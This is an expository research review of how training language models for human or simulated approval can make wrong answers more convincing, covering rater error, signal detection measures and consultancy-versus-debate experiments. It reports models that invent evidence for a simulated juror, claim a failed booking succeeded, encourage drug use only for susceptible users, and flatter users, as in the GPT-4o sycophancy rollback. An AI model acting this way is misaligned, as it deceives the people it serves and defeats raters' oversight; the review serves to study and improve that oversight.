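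The model being trained saw only the first 482 tokens of each story. Using GPT-4o as a judge, Chandna and colleagues found that the shortened story lacked enough information to answer the question in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. The model could usually do no better than guess and argue well for its guess. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, their model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

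This is close to the earlier example of 1,000 questions, where accuracy stays at one half and training can only make the answers more convincing. An ordinary developer would try hard to avoid this situation.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result seems to have depended on the older model or the prompts as well as on the missing text.

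They didn't retrain with the task-specific reward or on the programming task, and they didn't repeat the human study. The model is still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured whether people find those errors more convincing than the ones it made before training.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed reward was part of the design. They wanted to simulate supervision by people who don't have time to check a long text. They never told the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so. They added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to process them in full. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper never explained this choice. An appendix table lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but a reader could easily take that for an abbreviation. Chandna and colleagues also said that the judges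 in the earlier study, whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model, had help such as verified quotations or an opposing debater.

The critique is largely right about the question-answering results. Even a hurried rater can search the story for a quotation, so the reward model was worse at judging answers than the people it stood in for. The experiment still shows that a model trained to satisfy a reward model that can't check the facts can produce arguments that also mislead people who can check some of them. But the 24-point rise in false positives is weak evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

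The programming result holds up better. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. The programming reward also had roughly the same blind spot as the evaluators, since Wen and colleagues had modelled it on the evaluators' testing habits. But with only ten evaluators, the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant ($p=0.049$).

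These results can't show whether evaluators in the two tasks neglected the model's incentives or just couldn't find the errors in time.

### Rewarding persuasion directly

Developers can also reward a model for changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them.

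To make some of the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. In two Llama models, this raised the average change in opinion by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points, with no clear gain in persuasion.

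The difference was larger between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training to show which change was responsible.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many factual claims. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with such claims, and each extra one was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They estimate that a chatbot with every persuasive advantage they studied would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven false claims, compared with about one in their average condition.

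Raters who are impressed by the amount of information in an answer would push a model in the same direction. But participants in these experiments reported their political opinions, not whether they believed particular claims. The results therefore show that selecting for persuasion can produce more false claims, but not that it makes each false claim more believable.

### Inventing evidence for a simulated juror

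In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used persuasion as the reward for reinforcement learning. The cases were criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model (Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B) played the prosecutor and was given a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played the juror, who couldn't see the list and stated a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

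The prosecutor's instructions included "Be honest about what you present." Against a stubborn juror whose belief began at 10%, the prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps. The juror's belief rose by 0.86 on average, compared with 0.49 and 0.37 for the two models before training. Trained prosecutors also more often distorted real evidence and told the juror what to believe. Trained models also invented more facts when selling a house or giving nutrition advice.

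Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own invented claims were true. Inventions from later in training were easier to recognize, but the later models were worse at recognizing inventions in general, and worse still when asked in the middle of the trial. Some of what looks like lying may therefore be a failure to notice that a claim has no support. Crude inventions probably worked because the juror had nothing to check them against, much as the reward model had no access to the story.

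Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. The most effective was a penalty for each of eleven misaligned strategies, such as inventing evidence or making threats:

$$\text{reward}=\text{rise in belief}+0.1\times\text{format score}-0.3\times\text{number of misaligned strategies used}.$$

A stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so using three of these strategies cancels the largest possible gain. Each pair in the table lists the figure for the 4B model first and the 8B model second.

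| Remedy | Misaligned strategies per trial | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed and forbidden strategies in the prompt | Down 6% and 14% before training | The benefit faded during training |
| List, plus honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Down 45% and 16% before training | Much of the benefit faded |
| List, plus penalties | Down 57% and 55% after training | Persuasion rose by only 27% and 26% |
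| List, examples and penalties | Down 72% and 61% after training | Persuasion rose by 31% and 49% |
| Extra training to detect inventions | Almost the same as without it | Detection became nearly perfect |

In the last row, models that could recognize an invented claim almost every time still invented evidence because doing so won approval. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a more knowledgeable model will be more honest.

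Part of the measured improvement from penalties could come from the trained model learning what the auditor misses, because the same auditor model assigned the penalties and later counted the misaligned strategies. Penalties also reduced pressure and threats more than they reduced falsehoods, which are the bigger problem for a rater trying to judge accuracy.

Above all, the juror was a language model, and nobody knows whether people would have believed the invented evidence. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) likewise made a small model more persuasive by training it against simulated listeners. The 45 people in the study only judged whether the listeners' changes of mind looked reasonable. Automated measures of persuasiveness also disagree with one another. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026)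 ran nine published measures on the same fifteen models, and seven different models ranked first on at least one. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.25, even without the one unreliable measure.

### Training on users' thumbs-up

Carroll, a critic of Wen and colleagues' experiment, accepts that training for approval can teach a model to mislead people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that it did so when the approval came from simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, in repeated rounds on conversations with especially positive or negative ratings.

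In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This is the same problem as the hidden error message in Lang and colleagues' theory, but in a trained language model.

In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist, and some of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users gave such feedback, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while treating everyone else properly. An average rating or a spot check of typical conversations would hide this. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

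Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better. The booking chatbot stopped lying about the ticket, but it began trying to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users aren't representative of real ones, but argue that this matters less than it seems because a small minority of users with such habits would be enough to cause the problem. They also point out that paid raters have some protection. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. This protection is weaker when raters chat with the model themselves, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers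 did.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

If users reward a chatbot for agreeing with them, a wrong answer can win approval without a clever argument. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for a preference for agreement in comparisons Anthropic had collected to train a helpful assistant. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people somewhat preferred the answer that matched the user's beliefs. They also preferred truthful answers, so the two preferences conflicted when the user was wrong.

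Many users are right, so agreeing with them is often the correct response. For this reason, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They examined three datasets: Anthropic's comparisons, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. Each gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

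| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

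The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. This counts against the idea that raters teach models to flatter because they like flattery. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people strongly preferred answers that endorsed a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim. These voters are users who bring their own requests, while Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with the model as a paid task. The difference fits Hagenbach and Saucet's finding that people are least sceptical when doubt would hurt their pride, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

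Even a weak preference for agreement could still matter. Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward whatever scores highest, and a reward model that gives a small bonus for agreement will give it repeatedly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even raters who reward agreement for good reasons may train a model to agree in general.

Sycophancy can come from sources other than ratings. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without any further training.

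*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence on how people respond to sycophancy. The 11 leading models it tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer 51% of the time on posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged that writer to be in the wrong.

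In three experiments, 2,405 participants received either a sycophantic or a more critical response about a personal conflict. Some imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum, while others discussed one from their own lives in a live chat. The sycophantic response left people more convinced they were in the right, by 25% in the live chat and by 43% and 62% in the imagined conflicts. It also made them less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. Even so, they rated it as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

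For the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues used cases where the forum had found the person at fault, so the higher-rated response was one that most outsiders would have rejected. In the real conflicts, the model had only one person's account, so it is harder to say who was right. The researchers didn't train a model on these ratings, but a developer who did would reward the response that distorted people's judgment.

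### Two cases from 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and the company began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI explained that May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

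Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the model did well on standard evaluations, none of which specifically measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, we can't tell from its account how much of the problem came from the ratings. But the trial had an obvious weakness, because it relied on the approval of the same people the model was flattering.

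In the other case, from the same month, Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score that ranked it second on the LMArena leaderboard, as Chatbot Arena was then called. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version it released for download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that voters had judged, in which the experimental version often wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena later tested it.

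The case shows how much approval a developer can gain by tuning a model for the people who judge it, and why a high score from voters is weak evidence that a model is accurate. The drop of 30 places doesn't show that the experimental version made wrong answers more convincing, because voters did not have to check whether an answer was correct. The two versions may also have differed in more than style.

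## How can incentive neglect be told apart from other rater errors?

A rater who approves a convincing wrong answer may have failed to allow for the model's training. The rater may instead have run out of time, trusted the answer because it came from a computer, or liked its style. The verdict looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ, since explaining the model's training won't help a rater who needed more time.

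### Other reasons for approving a wrong answer

The simplest alternative to incentive neglect is that raters lack time or knowledge. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources better when they had enough time. But lack of time doesn't explain every error. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI system. Wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't change that rate, although it seemed to make the errors larger.

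Another alternative is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Automation bias would also lead someone to trust a faulty satnav, even though it wasn't trained to win approval. The opposite error can be more common. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

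Raters may also simply like certain features. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was more strongly associated with people's ratings than any other feature studied. Ratings were 5.56 points higher with a one standard deviation increase in length, compared with 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt.

A preference for longer answers is hard to tell apart from good judgment, because longer answers are often better. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the better one 99.3% of the time. *JudgmentBench* therefore generated longer versions of the weaker outputs and asked some of the same annotators to judge again.

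A liking for confident prose can overlap with incentive neglect. Some raters show neglect by giving confidence the weight it deserved before training, when they would give it less if they thought about how the model learned to write. Others enjoy confident answers and would reward them even after thinking about this.

Finally, the rater may have reasoned correctly from evidence that has become nearly uninformative. The 53% rater in the earlier example discounted correctly and still approved 425 wrong answers. A small study in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) suggests that a model's arguments can be this unhelpful. Its 19 participants judged answers with 83.6% accuracy when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification.

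### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose this theory as a framework for human oversight of AI.

The theory treats convincingness as a matter of degree. Correct answers are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap, and the rater approves any answer above some threshold. If $H$ is the share of correct answers that the rater approves and $F$ is the false positive rate, then

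$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(F)\big],$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average correct answer and the average wrong one. At zero, the rater can't tell them apart. The criterion, $c$, is the distance from the midpoint between the two groups to the rater's threshold, and a negative value means that the rater leans towards approval.

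These formulas assume that both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that researchers can test this assumption with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no verdicts.

Suppose the rater in the earlier example approves whatever looks convincing:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
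| Correct answers approved | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong answers approved | 30% | 85% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1.37 | 0.61 |
| Criterion, $c$ | −0.16 | −1.34 |

A rater whose standard never changed can still produce these figures, which make the rater seem much more lenient as well as worse at telling right from wrong. If the threshold is at zero, the average correct answer is 0.84 above it before training, and the average wrong answer is 0.52 below it. After training, they are 1.64 and 1.04 above it. Because $c$ is measured from the midpoint between the two groups, it changed when the answers moved, even though the threshold did not.

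Witt, Taylor and colleagues show the same thing with a visual illusion in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated observers who judged whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). Tails on the ends made every line look 13% longer or 13% shorter. The observers always used a cut-off of 6 cm, but the tails changed their measured criterion without changing $d'$. Approval training could similarly make all answers look better, although in the example it also narrows the gap between right and wrong ones.

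A change in $c$ therefore doesn't show that a rater became more trusting. The rater may simply not have raised the threshold when the model changed, either because of incentive neglect or because they had no way of knowing about the change.

Confidence and response times may not distinguish incentive neglect from other rater errors either. In *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, Chen and Rahnev had 85 people guess which of two distributions a number came from. Hints about the likelier or better-paid answer produced patterns in confidence and response times that other researchers had treated as signs of altered perception. To find out why raters approve an answer, researchers need to vary what the raters know.

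### What more suspicion can't repair

After training, the rater in the example could raise the threshold to the new midpoint, bringing $c$ back to zero. The rater would then approve 62% of correct answers and 38% of wrong ones. Accuracy would rise from 55% to 62%, still below the 75% before training. To get the false positive rate back down to 30%, the rater would have to reject 47% of correct answers, up from 20% before training.

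The best threshold also depends on what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for people who check AI-assisted work for errors. Adapted to a rater who approves correct answers, it means approving an answer only if

$$\frac{P(\text{this convincingness}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{this convincingness}\mid\text{wrong})}>\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{correct})}\times\frac{\text{cost of approving a wrong answer}}{\text{cost of rejecting a correct one}}.$$

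Suppose half the answers are correct and approving a wrong one is three times as bad as rejecting a correct one. The ideal rater would approve 45% of correct answers before the model is trained to win approval and only 7% afterwards, because hardly any answer would then be convincing enough. This rater might look far too suspicious, even though their standard is right.

In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, greater leniency alone couldn't explain the extra errors, which points to lost sensitivity. When half the answers are correct, the gap between the approval rates for correct and wrong answers, $H-F$, equals one minus twice the error rate. This gap fell from about 14 percentage points to −17 with the task-specific reward, and from about 18 to 4 with the general one. These figures are approximate because the models weren't right exactly half the time. Evaluators who had only been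 more suspicious would have rejected more wrong answers, but also about as many more correct ones.

Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar problem in factories, where quality inspectors catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because their standard for calling an item faulty has changed. Remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had instead become less able to see the faults.

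### An experiment that would isolate neglect

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying both the model's training and what raters know about it:

1. Researchers collect correct and wrong answers from one model before and after approval training.
2. They randomly assign raters to two groups. One group learns how the training worked and which version wrote each answer, and the other learns neither.
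3. Raters state the probability that each answer is correct, under a payment rule that rewards honest probabilities. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged answers of 50%, and they warn against treating their evaluators' confidence ratings as true probabilities.
4. At the end, raters estimate how many correct and wrong answers out of 100 would look convincing. Asking earlier might prompt them to think about the model's training and so weaken the neglect.
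5. Researchers compare each rater's probabilities with two Bayesian benchmarks, one based on the true rates and one based on the rater's own estimates.

The second benchmark matters because a rater can reason well from a mistaken idea of what training does. Walker and colleagues raised the same issue about the readers of the Castro essays.

The uninformed group also needs a fair benchmark. If half the answers come from each version, 60% of the convincing ones are correct. A perfect reasoner who knew about the mixture but not which version produced each answer would therefore estimate 60%, not 53%.

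The table shows how to read the informed group's judgments of convincing answers from the trained model, of which 53% are correct.

| Average probability stated | Rater's estimate of how often each kind of answer looks convincing | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | Correct 95%, wrong 85% | The discount is right. Any remaining false positives come from weak evidence or a low standard for approval. |
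| 73% | Correct 95%, wrong 85% | The rater knows what training did but doesn't use it. This is the clearest case of incentive neglect. |
| 73% | Correct 80%, wrong 30% | The rater reasons correctly but underestimates the effect of training. |
| 40% | Correct 95%, wrong 85% | The rater discounts too much. |

If informed raters say 53% and uninformed raters say 73%, the uninformed group mainly lacked information. If informed raters mark down answers from both versions equally, the explanation has made them generally suspicious. A third group could read an irrelevant notice of the same length, to check whether any notice would have the same effect.

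Other additions would test the remaining explanations. More time should help raters who were rushed, and telling some raters that a person wrote the answers should reduce automation bias. Researchers could also ask raters to choose between two answers and estimate the probability that each is correct. A rater who gives both the same probability but keeps choosing the more confident one prefers confident answers but doesn't mistakenly believe they are more likely to be correct.

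No published study appears to have run this full design on human raters. Wen and colleagues varied the training but didn't tell evaluators about it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) varied what people knew. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a warning that chatbots can be prompted to persuade cut the change in political attitudes by about half. But every chatbot was set up to persuade, and the experiments didn't compare models before and after training. Political attitudes also have no correct answers to measure against, so there is no way to tell whether a reduction of half was too small or too large.

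*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossed experiment with signal detection measures, but its overseers were language models. Five models checked restaurant recommendations that came with increasingly detailed accounts of how an assistant had supposedly verified them. The overseers still caught errors, because the evidence against a wrong recommendation was always visible, but the detail made some of them more likely to reject correct recommendations. The most susceptible model rejected 58% of correct recommendations without an account and 96% with the most detailed one. Counting only the errors caught would not have revealed this increase.

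The gap in the evidence reflects a wider separation between fields. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, notes that researchers have rarely applied decades of work on biased judgment to how people evaluate open-ended text.

### Fitting a model of the rater

With data from such an experiment, researchers could fit models of how each rater updates beliefs. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) shows how this might work. In one scenario, a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner recommends a credit card and earns a referral bonus of between nothing and $1,000. Participants judged the card, then rated how much each adviser cared about them and how attractive each bonus was. The model assumes that the adviser tries to maximize

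$$b\times(\text{value to the listener})+(1-b)\times(\text{value to the adviser}),$$

where $b$ measures benevolence, and that the listener reasons backwards from the recommendation. For a rater, a high $b$ would mean believing that training mostly rewarded accuracy.

In scenarios about credit cards, houses and medicines, the average judgments of 626 people correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. This is good evidence that people don't generally ignore incentives, but weaker evidence that they discount by the right amount, because people who always applied half the warranted discount could also produce a perfect correlation. The researchers also fitted three of the model's parameters to the same judgments, and participants saw the bonuses side by side, which made them hard to overlook. *Under the Influence* (2026) contrasts this result with newer work in which listeners failed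 to guard against speakers who exploited the listeners' inferences.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe several other models that could be fitted to raters, though they used them to control simulated jurors. One is Grether's formula, which gives separate weights to the evidence and to prior beliefs:

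$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{message})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{message})}=\left[\frac{P(\text{message}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{message}\mid\text{wrong})}\right]^{\beta}\left[\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}\right]^{\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ gives Bayes' rule. A rater with $\beta$ above 1 reads too much into the message, and one with $\alpha$ below 1 pays too little attention to how often the model is right overall. The prior odds are even in the 1,000-question example, so $\alpha$ has no effect there. Measuring $\alpha$ would require sets of questions on which the model's accuracy differed.

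The formula can also describe an error without explaining it. If $\beta$ is calculated from the true rates after training, the 73% rater has a $\beta$ of about 8.8, which suggests an extreme overreaction to weak evidence. If it is calculated from the old rates, which this rater still believes, $\beta$ is exactly 1. The rater's judgments of unconvincing answers can distinguish the two explanations. A rater with a $\beta$ of 8.8 would give these answers almost no chance of being correct, whereas a rater with out-of-date beliefs would say 22%, close to the true 25%.

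Another model in the same paper, affine distortion, takes a weighted average of the Bayesian belief and a reference belief. It gives the cursed belief described earlier when the reference is the prior, and the formula for partial discounting when the reference is the face-value belief. In a third model, motivated updating, people choose the weight by balancing accuracy against closeness to a belief they favour. This model might describe users who rate a chatbot's comments on their own work.

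Researchers should fit these models to individual raters where possible, because an average can hide a split like the one among readers of the assigned pro-Castro essay. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) simulate credulous and vigilant listeners in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*. The credulous listeners learn quickly from cooperative speakers but are easily misled by selective truths, while the vigilant ones learn more slowly but get closer to the truth, even when speakers aim only to persuade.

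Choosing the wrong model of the listener could mislead developers who test persuasion on simulated people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), an ordinary language model playing the listener moved 0.076 towards a naive persuader's position. A listener built from a structured network of beliefs moved 0.069 away from it.

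## What do judges do when they know the AI may be arguing for a wrong answer?

Wen and colleagues' evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging. In a consultancy experiment, an adviser called the consultant argues for one of two answers, whether or not that answer is right, and the judge may know that the consultant is there to persuade. This is the closest existing test of whether people discount an AI's arguments when they have a reason to.

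Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a "worst-case variant" of RLHF in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. It is harsher than real training in two ways. A coin flip decides which answer the consultant defends, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time, while a model trained with RLHF may be right much more often. The consultant also sets out to defend a falsehood in those cases, while an RLHF model may only drift into doing so. But consultancy judges can usually question the consultant, while most raters just read a finished output.

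Consultancy is also a version of Jones and Harris's assigned essays in which one side is correct. A coin flip picked the consultant's side, so their arguing for an answer is no evidence that it's right. A judge who knows this should give the consultant's answer an average probability of 50% over many sessions, moving up or down in each one only because of the evidence. But siding with consultants more than half the time isn't necessarily a mistake. If their case brings the judge to 60% in four sessions out of five and to 10% in the fifth, the average is still 50%, and a perfect reasoner would side with them in four of the five.

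### What the judges knew

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, to serve as both judges and debaters, so the judges knew that a consultant had to defend whichever answer it was assigned. They saw the right answer after every session, and in regular meetings they shared ways to catch a dishonest consultant, such as confronting it with a plausible story for the other answer. They earned an hourly wage and competed on a leaderboard that rewarded them for reporting honest probabilities.

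The other studies used judges who knew less, or may have known less:

- Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, trained 30 paid annotators and kept 21. These judges didn't know whether a particular consultant was defending the right answer, and they got no feedback after their training.
- Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Their main account of the design explains that consultants defended an assigned position, but not whether the judges knew this.
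- Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people, 80 of them in consultancy. The screen before a debate told judges which debater would argue for which statement. The published procedure mentions no notice telling consultancy judges that the consultant's side was arbitrary.

None of these studies told some judges that the AI might be arguing for a wrong answer and withheld this from others, so they can't show how much knowing it helps. Michael and colleagues' results are the most useful here because their judges certainly knew.

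All four studies also tested debate, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers. The table shows how often human judges chose the correct answer from two options. Where the starting column has two figures, the first is for consultancy and the second for debate.

| Study and advisers | Before any argument | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
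| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 61%, 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 51%, 41% | 49% | 58% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ. In the two earlier studies, judges answered questions about science fiction stories they couldn't read, and software confirmed that the advisers' quotations were genuine. In Rahman and colleagues' study, advisers cited reference sources on COVID-19. In Carro and colleagues' study, debaters argued about little-known science and technology in turns of up to 100 words.

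### Suspicious judges who still believed the wrong answer

In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants who defended a wrong answer convinced judges 40% of the time. If half the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that honest ones succeeded about 88% of the time and that judges sided with the consultant in about 64% of sessions. The judges had every reason to be wary and could clearly tell good arguments from bad ones, but they still often accepted wrong answers.

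One pair of transcripts shows why wariness wasn't enough. The judges had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to two Cubans. In the first transcript, a consultant defended the wrong answer, that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge was plainly suspicious and asked "what would a dishonest debater use to justify the A argument". The consultant admitted that the Cubans are later arrested with the weapons, but said it would be hard to build a case on that. Its plot summary left out that Pashkov had planted the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge never reached the right answer. In the second transcript, a debate, another judge at first gave the wrong answer a probability of 70%. Then the debater defending the right answer quoted the passage about the invoice, and the judge finished 99% sure of that answer.

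Missing evidence was the most common problem in both early studies. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of the consultant. In Khan and colleagues' study, the figure was 74%. Only 14% of those errors involved the plainest kind of misplaced trust, in which the judge went along with the consultant without any plausible evidence.

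Even so, the judges may still be neglecting incentives. A consultant that presents no evidence for the other answer is like a seller who doesn't disclose quality, and a sceptical judge should count the silence against it. But the inference is weaker here than in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game, because an honest consultant may have no contrary evidence to show. Khan and colleagues point out that the judge can't distinguish this case from one where a dishonest consultant is hiding evidence.

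Judges in consultancies with human advisers picked the right answer three times out of four, but they were too confident when they were wrong. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus a small penalty for every extra round. The average score was −1.24 in these consultancies and −0.89 in debates with human advisers. The consultancy judges would have scored higher, at −1, by saying 50% and stopping at once. Their average was lower partly because of the penalty and partly because of their overconfidence.

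Debate reduced this overconfidence but did not eliminate it. The typical gap between judges' stated confidence and their accuracy was 17 percentage points after human consultancy and 11 after human debate. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues' judges were also better calibrated after debate, and tended to be slightly underconfident.

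### More persuasive consultants

The same judges were much harder to fool when the consultant was GPT-4. They rejected its wrong answers 87% of the time but accepted its right ones only 74% of the time, so they sided with it in fewer than half of the sessions. If anything, they discounted its arguments too much. GPT-4 was bad at defending falsehoods in 2023, and sometimes revealed that it was lying when a judge asked about the other answer. Catching it in a lie gave judges a strong clue that its answer was wrong, but they could never be sure it was honest just because they hadn't caught it.

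Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive by having the model write up to 32 versions of each argument and another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, because those arguing for wrong answers gained more persuasiveness than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the model good at defending correct answers, so it had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. In debates, the same kind of selection raised the judge's accuracy.

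The evidence from human judges is similar but more limited. When Khan and colleagues used weaker models with human judges, consultants arguing for wrong answers fooled people less often, but debates also helped less. The experiments used different questions, which could explain some of the difference.

Models have since become much better at arguing for wrong answers. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people took a quiz while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. The model was more persuasive than the paid humans whether it argued for right answers or wrong ones, and people's accuracy rose or fell accordingly.

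The model's influence also declined over repeated rounds. People may have learned to discount its style, as receivers did in the disclosure game, but fatigue or annoyance could produce the same decline. A general loss of trust would lead people to discount good advice as well as bad. A rater who judges hundreds of outputs might become harder to persuade in the same way, but if the model is still being trained on those ratings, its style can change too.

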